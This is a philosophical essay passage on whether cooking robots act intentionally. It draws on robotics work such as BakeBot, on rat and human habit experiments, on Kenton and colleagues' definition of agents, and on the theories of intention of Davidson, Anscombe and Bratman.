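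Bordini concludes that recipes have to leave out details to be repeatable, and that they get their flavours from the dishes people make with them. Someone could object that the tomatoes of 1800 and of today are different ingredients, so they make two different recipes. But the tomatoes of 1950 and 1975 also differ a little, and if every such difference counts, each pizza has its own recipe that nobody can ever repeat.

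If that is right, the text of a recipe doesn't generally determine the flavour, and "season to taste" only makes this explicit. This partly supports the cook's side, because a robot won't reach the right flavour just by following the text more closely. But the robot may not need a palate either. The user who picked a picture supplied a standard that wasn't in the recipe, and a machine then cooked to it.

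### The bread machine and the people around it

A machine can also seem to have a skill that the people around it are supplying. In 1995, the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed that a home bread-making machine and its manual had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have but can't state. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions, and that its users make up for the rest. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" in a "rearranged world". Someone still has to buy suitable flour and judge whether the loaf is any good.

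Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of action, which DevelopSense, a software-testing site, explains with everyday examples. People want to perform "mimeomorphic" actions, such as a golf swing, the same way every time, and a machine can reproduce them by copying the movements. "Polimorphic" actions, such as holding a conversation, properly vary with the social situation, so copying the movements usually fails. Measuring out 8 g of salt is mimeomorphic. Seasoning for a guest who likes bland food is closer to polimorphic, since the considerate thing might be to add less salt, put salt on the table or ask.

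People can act intentionally both when they repeat the same movements and when they vary them. A cook who measures salt as uniformly as a machine still does it on purpose, so variation can't be what makes her action intentional. For the same reason, copying her movements isn't enough for a machine to copy her intention.

A robotic wok called Robby shows the same division of labour in restaurants. The Los Angeles Times column *Robots are heading into the kitchen. Should we welcome them?* (2026) describes it making fried rice in about four minutes. Robby heats and spins the rice and releases the sauces, while a chef adds the sausage, eggs and shrimp when an on-screen countdown reaches each step. Dozens of restaurants use the machine, and the columnist counted the fried rice among the best dishes of the month. Here it is the chef who acts on a cue, and nobody would conclude that the chef adds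 the shrimp unintentionally.

### From BakeBot to the almond cookies

Engineers have been trying for years to get robots to work from ordinary recipes. *Interpreting and Executing Recipes with a Cooking Robot*, by Bollini, Tellex and colleagues, describes an early attempt called BakeBot, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built on a two-armed research robot called the PR2. People set out measured ingredients in bowls and told the system what was in each. The program represented the kitchen as a state, made up of the unused ingredients and the contents of the mixing bowl, baking sheet and oven. Actions such as pouring, mixing and baking changed the state, and each was available only in suitable states, so the robot couldn't mix an empty bowl.

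The recipe's text became a reward function, which gives possible courses of action a score. If d<sub>j</sub> is the jth sentence of the recipe, the program searched for the sequence of states S<sub>1</sub> … S<sub>K</sub> that maximised

Σ<sub>j</sub> R(d<sub>j</sub>, S<sub>m</sub> … S<sub>n</sub>)

where S<sub>m</sub> … S<sub>n</sub> is the stretch of the plan matched with that sentence. R is a probability model of how well the two fit. The team trained it on 45 recipes that they had labelled with the correct actions, so that it picked up which words tend to go with which actions. For "Add sugar and beat to a cream", the resulting plan was to pour the sugar into the bowl and mix. The words "to a cream" had no effect on when the mixing stopped, because the robot had no way to tell how well mixed the batter was.

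On 15 new recipes, the program produced exactly the right plan for 49% of the 92 sentences, but for only four whole recipes. The physical robot finished 16 of 27 attempts at one kind of chocolate biscuit, taking 142 minutes on average. *Following Recipes with a Cooking Robot* (Bollini, 2012) reports that a later version made edible cookies in all five attempts, across two recipes. The team had changed the robot's surroundings considerably to make these results possible. In their comparison of BakeBot with a person filmed making brownies, setting out measured ingredients in advance eliminated 67% of the person's actions.

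BakeBot chose its plan from many possible ones, whereas the step robot worked through a fixed list. But BakeBot's reward measured only how well the plan fitted the text, not whether the biscuits were good or whether anyone wanted them. Given the salted stock and a bowl holding 8 g of salt, BakeBot would have added all 8 g.

In 2015, the British company Moley announced a robotic kitchen that copies a cook's movements instead of following a written recipe. Tuccini and colleagues explain that cameras and sensors record a chef at work, and a pair of robot arms with hands repeats the chef's actions. This works only if the utensils and other surroundings match the chef's as closely as possible. The recording captures what the chef did but not why, so nothing in it would lead the robot to add less salt when the stock is already salted.

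Van Trijp and colleagues returned to written recipes, with more attention to what the text leaves out. Their program turns each instruction into a partial plan with open questions. For example, "116 grams sugar" becomes an operation for fetching and measuring. The phrase gives the ingredient and the amount, and the program looks for the remaining answers in a simulated kitchen, a store of facts about food and a memory of the recipe so far. They also designed the operation to run in reverse, so if a person has already measured out some sugar, the program can check the amount against the recipe. The program ran only in simulation, with a grammar of 56 hand-written constructions. The group has published 30 annotated recipes for testing other systems.

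Hand-written grammars now seem outdated. Schön reports that Değerli and Tatlisu found in 2023 that ChatGPT could produce usable recipes for established dishes and adapt them to gluten-free or vegetarian diets, with satisfactory results in every case they tried. Filling in what a recipe's wording omits is now the easier part, and progress on handling food has been slower.

### Kitchen robots in 2026

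In December 2026, a humanoid robot from the company Tau Robotics made its founder a burger from start to finish and then tidied up. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company filmed this in one continuous take and sped up the footage fourfold. BakeBot couldn't have come close to this. But the company's film shows only one success, not how often the robot fails or how it would manage in someone else's kitchen.

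*China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot called SeeLight S1 that fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes. The first 100 of these robots have since gone into household testing. UniX AI is also testing its Panther robot on simple meals in real homes, where handling objects amid everyday clutter is still a major challenge, according to Fox News' *Home robot cooks, cleans and organizes your life*.

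Machines built for one kind of cooking are faster. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) reports on one in Changsha that makes chili fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning.

Food is hard for robots to handle because it changes as they work with it. On a meal assembly line, each scoop from a pan leaves a crater and more food slides in, so the next scoop starts from a different surface. *Learning a Food World Model That Predicts the Next State* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict both the weight of each scoop and the surface it leaves, using camera images of the pan before and after the scoop and a scale that weighs what the robot removed. Its error in predicting weight was 9% lower than the error from assuming that the robot would pick up the amount commanded. A simpler statistical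 method predicted weight slightly better but couldn't predict the surface.

Robots can also learn to judge progress visually. In *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (2025), a robot arm learned to mash, spread and slice by tracking how much of the food had visibly changed. Training on the real robot took about three hours for spreading and about an hour and a half each for mashing and slicing.

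The industry doesn't regard the problem as solved. *Chef Robotics Advances Bi-Manual Physical AI System for Prep Table Food Assembly* (Perishable News, 2026) carries a statement from the robot maker Chef Robotics that general-purpose robot models aren't sufficient for wet, sticky and irregular food, and that less structured kitchens are harder to automate. The company has a reason to make the first claim because it sells a specialised alternative, but the second claim fits what the home trials have found.

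### Principle or engineering?

Some of the claims Tuccini and colleagues made in 2020 now seem dated. They held that robots, unlike cooks, don't become more skilled through experience of a task. That is hard to maintain now that robots learn from practice and from their own production records. They also treated recognising when something has "browned" as a human skill, partly innate and partly learned, but a camera can now do something very similar.

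Their doubts about ordinary kitchens have weakened less. Robots have begun to prepare simple meals in homes, but no one has shown that a robot can make whatever recipe it is given in whatever kitchen it is put in. The recent results also don't address their best example, pizza dough. How the dough rises depends on the flour, yeast, warmth and humidity, and an experienced cook checks it by touch. Schön likewise thinks that cooks can tell by touch when a dough has gone wrong, and that no text can convey how.

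These look like engineering problems. BakeBot's makers suggested that a robot could tell when onions have cooked "until translucent" by using a colour camera, or thermal imaging if translucency correlates with a certain temperature. They expected robots with good enough sensors to surpass human chefs. Even Collins, who thinks no one can spell out context-dependent actions, predicts this only "for now and the foreseeable future" and does not prove that it is impossible.

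Better sensors won't determine how salty the soup should be. Machines share this problem with hired cooks, who also have to find out what the diners like. A machine can get a standard from a number, a chosen picture or diners' ratings, and then cook to it. In principle, it seems a robot could detect that the stock is salted, add 3 g of salt and serve a soup that everyone enjoys.

Such a robot would remove one reason for denying that robots act intentionally, which is that they can't cope with anything their programmers didn't list. But it wouldn't show that the robot made the soup on purpose. The soup argument requires the goal to matter to the agent, and diners can't tell whether it does by eating the soup. A bread machine can make an excellent loaf even though the bread doesn't matter to it. BakeBot's failure to finish 11 of its 27 batches doesn't settle the matter either, since a beginner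 who burns the soup was still making it on purpose.

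## Triggers, goals and preferences

A robot could add 3 g of salt to the salted stock in several ways. Its program might contain the rule "if the stock holds 5 g, add 3 g". The robot might instead add salt a gram at a time until a sensor reads 8 g. Or it might predict how the soup would turn out with each possible amount and choose the best. The soup would taste the same in every case, but the programs would do different things if the kitchen or the diners changed. The soup argument depends on such differences, because it attributes the robot's steps to triggers and the cook's to her needs and tastes.

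### Three control structures

A condition-action rule has the form "if C, do A", where C is the trigger and A is the step it sets off. C can be as complicated as the programmer likes, but the rule contains no description of what A leads to. It therefore works the same way whether A helps, has no effect or does harm.

A goal with a test for success has three parts: a description of some state, a way of checking whether that state holds, and something to do until it does. The robot that adds a gram at a time has the goal of 8 g of salt in the pot. It can handle stock that already contains 2 g or 6 g without a separate rule for each. But its test does not distinguish one failure from another. If the stock already contained 9 g, a robot that stopped only at exactly 8 g would keep adding salt until none was left.

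A preference ordering also ranks the failures. It ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal, and it does so consistently: if 8 g is better than 9 g, and 9 g is better than 10 g, then 8 g is better than 10 g. To choose a step, the system also needs to predict outcomes. If o(a) is the outcome it expects from step a, and u is a function that gives higher numbers to better outcomes, the system takes the available step with the largest u(o(a)). If the stock already contains 9 g, the system adds nothing, because adding more would lead to a worse outcome.

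A goal is the special case in which u takes only two values, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A condition-action rule isn't a special case of either, because it doesn't include outcomes.

### The salt calculation

Suppose the diner's ideal soup has a certain total amount of salt, and score each soup as

−(total salt − ideal)²

with both amounts in grams. A perfect soup scores 0 and everything else scores less. The squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones, so a soup that is 5 g out scores 25 times as badly as one that is 1 g out.

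With 5 g of salt in the stock and an ideal of 8 g, the rating robot scores adding nothing at −9, adding 1 g at −4, 2 g at −1, 3 g at 0, and 4 g at −1. It therefore adds 3 g, while the step robot adds its usual 8 g. If the diner's ideal then falls to 4 g, the stock is already too salty, and the rating robot's best option is to add nothing.

| Salt in the stock | Diner's ideal | Step robot | Rating robot |
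|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 8 g | adds 8 g, scores 0 | adds 8 g, scores 0 |
| 5 g | 8 g | adds 8 g, scores −25 | adds 3 g, scores 0 |
| 5 g | 4 g | adds 8 g, scores −81 | adds nothing, scores −1 |

The last −1 is due to the robot's limited equipment. If the robot could also ladle out a fifth of the stock and replace it with water, it could reduce the salt to 4 g and score 0.

To do this well, the rating robot must be able to find out how much salt is in the pot, what each of its steps would do, and what the diner likes now. An error about any of these lowers its score. If its salt sensor is stuck at zero, it adds 8 g and scores −25, just as the step robot does. If the salt valve releases twice what the robot commands, it adds 6 g instead of 3 g and scores −9. If the diner's ideal has fallen to 4 g but the robot still has 8 g stored, it adds 3 g and scores −16.

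As with "season to taste", evidence about the ideal has to come from the diner, but the robot can still act sensibly while unsure. If 8 g and 4 g are equally likely to be the ideal, adding 1 g, for a total of 6 g, gives the best average score.

### The blue-minimizing robot

With unsalted stock, an observer couldn't tell the two robots apart and would naturally say that both were trying to season the soup properly. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) warns against inferring goals from behaviour in this way. It describes an imaginary robot that moves forward, sweeping a camera round and measuring the colour of what it sees. When the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at the blue area and then moves on. An onlooker would probably conclude that the robot's goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

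Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector displays a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores it and keeps shooting harmlessly through the hologram. Next, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things.

Intelligence wouldn't help if it sat in a separate module with no influence on the program. The module could understand holograms perfectly while the laser kept firing at them. Similarly, the step robot could contain a language model able to explain why 13 g is too much, but the robot would still add 8 g unless that knowledge affected the salt valve.

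Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Someone could still claim that the robot has a goal by making the goal more specific, such as minimising whatever looks blue through its current camera, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. If we have to rewrite the goal after each failure, it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the program. The people who built the robot may well have had a goal, such as fighting terrorists in blue uniforms, but Alexander argues that it is a mistake to assign their goal to the robot, which is the same point as premise 4 of the soup argument.

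In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagines a robot that really does rank outcomes. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, counts every blue cell as bad, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. This robot would behave just like Alexander's, because it has a preference but can't correct its picture of the world. So shooting at holograms doesn't prove that a robot has only a trigger. An engineer could tell the two robots apart by editing the prediction in Wei Dai's so that shots no longer changed anything. That robot would then have no reason to fire. Alexander's robot has no such prediction to edit.

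### Choosing among many possible actions

Triggers can produce such purposeful-looking behaviour without preferences. Spurrett argues in *Affording Affordances* that creatures have preferences because they solve a problem of selection. An affordance, in the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term, is a possibility that an environment offers to a particular creature, as a chair offers a seat to someone of the right size. A hungry, thirsty animal with food on one side and water on the other has two affordances but can't eat and drink at the same time. Even with a single affordance, the animal has to select when to act, for how long and with how much effort, and acting uses energy that it could have used for something else.

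Simple inhibition can resolve some of these conflicts. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but while laying its own eggs it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't eat them. Nothing in the slug represents eating its eggs as a bad outcome. The hormone also prevents the slug from eating any other food nearby while it lays.

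Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover offered rats choices between rewarding brain stimulation and sugar solution, and sometimes made one option a bundle of both. As the amounts varied, the rats made quite fine trade-offs between the two rewards. Shizgal and Conover concluded that a rat must represent the value of such different rewards on a single scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a common scale is a good general solution, and leaves open whether it is the only one.

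In principle, a long enough list of triggers can reproduce any set of choices without a preference. If the salt in the stock and the diner's ideal amount each range over whole numbers from 0 to 10 g, 121 condition-action rules will reproduce every choice the rating robot makes. Ten sizes of pot would raise that to 1,210 rules. The formula for the score stays one line long, which is a good reason for engineers, or natural selection, to arrive at something like a preference. But because triggers could produce the same choices, Spurrett's argument can't show that any particular creature has a preference without a test of that creature.

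A preference, in Spurrett's sense, is a state inside a creature that tracks how valuable something is. The creature doesn't have to understand this state or know that it exists.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Spurrett mostly attaches values to behaviours, while allowing that they could attach to outcomes instead. The difference affects what a robot does when an outcome loses its value. Suppose one robot has learned that adding 3 g of salt is good, and another has learned that soup with 8 g is good and that adding 3 g produces it. If the diners stop liking salty soup, the second robot can change what it does as soon as it learns this. The first will keep adding 3 g until its own soups start getting bad scores.

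Psychologists have been testing rats for this difference since about 1980, using a method called outcome devaluation:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenters make the food unpleasant, usually by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat doesn't press the lever during this stage.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers any food.

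Withholding the food in the last stage is essential. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn directly that pressing brings something nasty, and might stop for that reason alone. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing and received another whatever they did. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference wasn't due to a stronger dislike in one group. According to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in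 Rats* (2006), the rats had earned only 100 rewards, 50 at one per press and 50 at about one per nine presses.

Christopher Adams tried longer training in 1982. As Nelson describes the experiment, some rats earned 100 rewards and others 500, at one reward per press, before half of each group acquired an aversion to the food. In a test without food, the rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it after 100 rewards, but just as much after 500. When the food returned, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups, so long training hadn't stopped them from disliking it. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) similarly reported that rats with an aversion pressed as much as other rats while no food came, and less once it did.

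Psychologists call this kind of lever pressing a habit because the lever and its surroundings trigger it whether or not the rat still wants the food. That makes it a learned condition-action rule.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the change. In another of Adams's experiments, rats pressed the lever 500 times for only 100 rewards. Those trained over two days still responded to the devaluation, but those trained over ten did not. Rats that got most of their food free, with the lever out of reach, also became insensitive, so exposure to the food seems to play a part. Habits also don't always form. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained on several actions and rewards at once remained sensitive to devaluation even after long practice.

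Researchers also disagree about whether a rat that fell ill after eating a food must taste it again before it works less to get it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that in earlier work, illness didn't reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the food again. Rescorla found an effect without a second taste. Balleine and Dickinson attribute the difference to how close the action is to the food. In the 2005 experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get a sugar solution. After a single illness, they did less of the second action straight away, but cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar again.

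The rating robot could pass a kitchen version of the test. If diners in another restaurant began giving salty soups low scores and the robot refitted its model to those scores, it would add less salt, even though nobody had complained about its own soup. This is because its model predicts scores for soups, not for the steps in making them. Like some of Balleine and Dickinson's rats, the robot needs new evidence about the outcome before it changes its behavior.

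### Looking for the same effect in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that a person who repeats an action many times, such as a cook who has salted thousands of soups, ends up like Adams's overtrained rats. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had trained for one. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five experiments in which longer training failed to produce a habit.

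In one of them, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come on that side. Responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other. Practising 33 times with each signal rather than twice made no significant difference. A version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal gave no clear sign of habits either. In a third experiment, a "stock market crash" made some coins in a game worthless, and 43 people avoided the worthless coins about equally well after 32 repetitions and after 160.

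The other two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure, in which people press keys for two snacks and then eat one of them until they want no more. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 key presses during training and the one-day group 1,897. In Amsterdam, the averages were 11,407 and 2,105. In both cities, the two groups cut back equally on pressing for the snack they had eaten. The results were nearly four times as likely if longer training had no effect on this reduction as they were if it had one.

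This doesn't prove that people can't form such habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that longer training might have worked, and that Tricomi's participants were in a noisy and possibly stressful brain scanner. They also cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form. In all five experiments, people kept responding to some extent for things they no longer wanted.

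Later designs have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on a phone app and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, although more engaged players were more likely to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour. Its first experiment excluded about half of the participants, and a revised version excluded about 30%.

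Neither side of the soup dispute can therefore assume that the practised cook supports its view. Some of her steps may well be habits, and her tastes don't guide those steps even though she still has them. But people can repeat an action thousands of times and still adjust when they learn that something has changed, so practice doesn't necessarily turn a cook into a step robot.

### Would it have acted differently?

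Besides changing what an outcome is worth, as in devaluation, experimenters can change what an action does. In a 1998 study that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets until they had earned either 120 or 360 on each. The experimenters then delivered a free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while those with more training went on pressing both as before. This kind of test has proved no easier to use in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that it failed to detect habit induction, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

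*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a definition that covers machines. It defines an agent as a system that would have had a different policy, or rule for choosing actions in different situations, if its actions had affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent in this sense, because it would have set a different price if its customers had cared less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, since it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

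Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes the way it intended only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left to end up on the right. A mouse with a fixed rule of heading right won't.

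Further changes can reveal what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions.

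Someone could fill the salt hopper with sugar. The step robot would then drop 8 g of sugar into the soup at minute 20. The robot with the goal of 8 g of salt does worse because it adds some sugar, detects no change in the salt reading, and adds more until the hopper is empty. Its feedback works only as long as the hopper does what its designers assumed. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has altered to cool the room. The rating robot passes only if it can revise its predictions about its own steps. If it can, one pinch that leaves the salt reading unchanged should be enough to make it less confident that the hopper dispenses salt.

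### When the programmer does the adapting

Kenton and colleagues add a qualification: although the thermostat itself wouldn't adapt to the altered heater, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, a training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally won't change once its makers have frozen it. They stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

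On this reasoning, the step robot and its programmers pass the test together, because the programmers would have written "add 3 g" if they had known about the salted stock. But the programmers do the adapting, so their redesign shouldn't count towards whether the robot makes the soup on purpose. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between causes that trigger a movement and causes that structure the system behind it fits this case well. The possibility of redesign supports premise 4, because the purpose belongs to the people who would do the redesigning.

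The boundary is less clear when the redesign is automatic. Suppose a routine refits the rating robot's model every night using the day's scores. If the routine runs inside the robot, excluding it would be arbitrary, since nobody treats a rat's learning as the work of an outside designer. If an engineer runs the same routine at head office and sends back the new model, the robot looks more like the thermostat, though the calculation is identical. The formal test doesn't resolve this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure identifies an agent at all. The fairest approach is to decide first what counts as part of the robot, and then to count only the changes that happen inside it.

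### Flexible control and having likes

The rating robot adds 3 g only because it expects a better soup from doing so, and it would add some other amount if it expected otherwise. Adding 3 g is therefore not a triggered step, even though every switch in the robot's circuits changes state when a certain voltage arrives, whatever that leads to. A sceptic might object that these switches mean the robot consists of triggers too. But neurons also fire when their inputs reach a threshold, and the sceptic presumably doesn't conclude that the cook has only triggers. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that only triggers can guide a programmed machine. It has to rest on the claim that machines lack needs and tastes.

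A programmer who knew which changes the examiners planned could also cheat on the test by writing a rule for each one, such as "if the hopper holds sugar, stop". No finite set of trials can rule this out, but it becomes hard to believe if the robot copes with changes its programmers never thought of.

Even a genuine pass shows less than the word "agent" suggests. Kenton and colleagues say that an agent acts because it "expects" a certain result, but they put the word in quotation marks, and their procedure tests only whether behaviour would change. The training process passes, although nobody thinks it enjoys anything. They also analyse a common design for learning systems, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts how well those actions will turn out. Their procedure finds two agents in a robot built this way, or one if the modeller describes it in less detail. The definition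 is useful for predicting what the robot will do, as they intended, but it isn't designed to show whether the result matters to the robot or to any part of it.

Adams's overtrained rats disliked the food, as they showed when it was reintroduced, but they kept pressing the lever. The rating robot, by contrast, changes its steps whenever the diners' tastes change, although nothing in its design amounts to liking or disliking soup. Anyone who says that the cook acts intentionally because her tastes guide her is therefore making two claims, that she has tastes and that they control the step in question. Devaluation and adaptation tests can provide evidence for the second claim, but a robot that passed them might still have no tastes.

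## Doing something on purpose

Premise 1 of the soup argument is that to act intentionally is to act for an end that counts for the agent. If so, a robot that seasons perfectly but has no needs or tastes may not be making soup on purpose. But the premise can't require the agent to care about the result for its own sake. A hired cook who dislikes soup and never meets the diners still salts it on purpose, because she wants her wages. How much "counts for the agent" should require depends on what makes an action intentional, which philosophers disagree about.

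### Reasons that cause actions

Many later theories start from Donald Davidson's account. As *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets it out, a person does A with the intention of doing B when three conditions hold:

1. The person has a favourable attitude towards doing B, which Davidson called a pro-attitude.
2. The person believes that by doing A they will do B.
3. The attitude and the belief cause the person to do A, in the right way.

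The cook favours bringing the soup up to 8 g of salt and believes that adding 3 g will do it, and together these cause her to reach for the salt. The causal link matters because she may also have reasons that she doesn't act on. For example, she might be glad to use up an old packet of salt, but if that didn't move her to act, it isn't why she salted the soup.

The words "in the right way" rule out lucky accidents. Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London". The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith's want and belief cause him to board, and he gets what he wanted, but only by chance.

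The accident can also happen inside the agent. A cook might want to ruin a rude guest's soup and know that emptying the salt jar into it would do that. If the idea horrifies her so much that her hand shakes and the jar tips over, her want and her belief have caused the salt to fall, but she didn't tip it in on purpose. In Davidson's version, a climber loosens his hold on a companion's rope. Davidson despaired of spelling out how wants and beliefs must cause an action for it to be done on purpose.

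The rating robot has something corresponding to each condition. It ranks soups, it predicts what 3 g of salt will do, and the ranking and prediction together cause it to open the valve. The same kind of accident could also happen if heat from the calculation made a faulty valve release 3 g. It is doubtful whether a ranking is a pro-attitude and a prediction is a belief. Davidson would have denied that the prediction is a belief, but he also denied that animals have beliefs, so his reason for excluding the robot would also exclude a dog.

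Davidson's account supports premise 1 only in a weak form. The agent has to favour the end, as the hired cook favours sending a salted soup out of the kitchen, but none of the three conditions involves needs or tastes.

### Asking "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. A person can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that" or "I couldn't help it". But answering "for no particular reason" doesn't reject it, just as answering "none" doesn't reject the question of how much money is in your pocket. A cook who idly hums as she stirs is therefore humming intentionally, though not for any end. If Anscombe is right, premise 1 is false as a claim about every intentional action. It could still be true of making soup, which people don't do idly.

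When there is a reason, each answer can prompt another "why?". Anscombe describes a man pumping water that someone has contaminated. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. The chain ends when the agent's answer shows what seems desirable about what he wants. We don't yet understand someone who says that he simply wants a saucer of mud, but we do once he says that he enjoys the smell. It would be odd to then ask what enjoyment is for.

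The cook can finish such a chain easily. She is adding 3 g to bring the soup to 8 g, she wants 8 g because it brings out the carrots, and she wants that because it is delicious. The last answer is often a need or a taste, as premise 2 says, but Anscombe allows others, such as that something is fun or a duty. A cook might make soup for a sick neighbour she dislikes, just because she promised to. So the "only because" in premise 2, which the soup argument depends on, looks false even of people.

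An engineer has to explain on the step robot's behalf why it added 8 g. It did so because its timer reached minute 20, which is a cause in the way that a slammed door causes somebody to jump. The engineer can add that the recipe's writer assumed unsalted stock, but that is the writer's reason, not the robot's.

We can answer more "why?" questions about the rating robot. It added 3 g to bring the soup to 8 g, and it aimed at 8 g because its model predicted the highest score there. These answers describe what really controlled the valve. But if someone asks what is good about a high score, the engineer can say only that the program selects it, or that diners enjoy soups that score well. The first answer doesn't show anything desirable about a high score, which was also the problem with wanting a saucer of mud. The diners' enjoyment is desirable, but it explains why people built the robot rather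 than why the robot added the 3 g.

A defender might reply that the cook's explanation simply ends at "it's delicious", as the robot's ends at "it scores highest". But suppose a programmer reverses the sign in the scoring formula, so that the robot makes the worst soup it can. The engineer would still say that the robot chose the soup with the highest score. That explanation, unlike "it's delicious", therefore doesn't tell us what is attractive about the soup. The defender can answer that if someone reversed the corresponding connections in the cook's brain, she would sincerely call the dreadful soup delicious. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether she would then like the soup or merely seek it out.

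Another of Anscombe's examples gives more support to the idea that the robot can act intentionally. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's notes, the notes are wrong. A recipe works like the shopping list, and a robot's log works like the notes. The step robot with a second scale corrects what it does to match its stored 8 g, so even a fairly simple machine can treat one record as a list and another as notes.

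### Having a recipe and having a plan

The cook decides on Wednesday to make soup on Friday. Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that such a decision is more than a strong desire, because it commits her. She can want both to make soup on Friday and to go out that evening, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she has decided, she treats the matter as settled unless something changes. She has to plan the steps, such as buying carrots on Thursday, and she turns down invitations that would clash.

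*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) objects to two claims it finds in Bratman: that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it switches a person from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. It argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes choices and learns from the difference between expected and actual outcomes, challenges both claims. The rating robot partly illustrates this, because it scores its options again before every step and so never settles anything, yet still cooks sensibly. It has no intention for Friday in Bratman's sense. But that alone doesn't show that it isn't acting intentionally now, since a cook can intentionally add a pinch of pepper on impulse, without having planned to.

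The computer scientist Martha Pollack used Bratman's work to separate two things that AI researchers had both called a plan. In *A Model of Plan Inference that Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, Pollack quotes Bratman's remark that a person's plan can be an abstract structure or a state of mind. Programs that generated plans used the first sense, in which a plan is a set of actions that produces a result in suitable circumstances. Pollack needed the second sense for a system that answered questions about computer mail, because people who ask for help often have plans that won't work. For example, someone who thinks Kathy is in hospital may plan to find out how she is by phoning her room. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't tell the caller how she is, but the caller still has a plan in the second sense.

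In Pollack's analysis, having a plan requires three beliefs and three intentions. The agent believes that it can do each act, that doing them all will achieve the goal, and that each act plays a part. It also intends to do each act, to do them as a way of achieving the goal, and for each to play its part.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses the word "recipe" for a set of actions that, under the right conditions, amounts to doing something larger. Each agent has a library of recipes, but can know one without planning to use it. A cook may know how to make tripe soup and intend never to make it. She can also have a plan before she has a complete recipe. In the paper's main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner together, and Kate has decided to make mushroom puffs but hasn't yet chosen a recipe. Her intention to make them commits her to finding one.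 She also intends that Dan be able to make his lasagne, which gives her a reason not to take the pan he needs.

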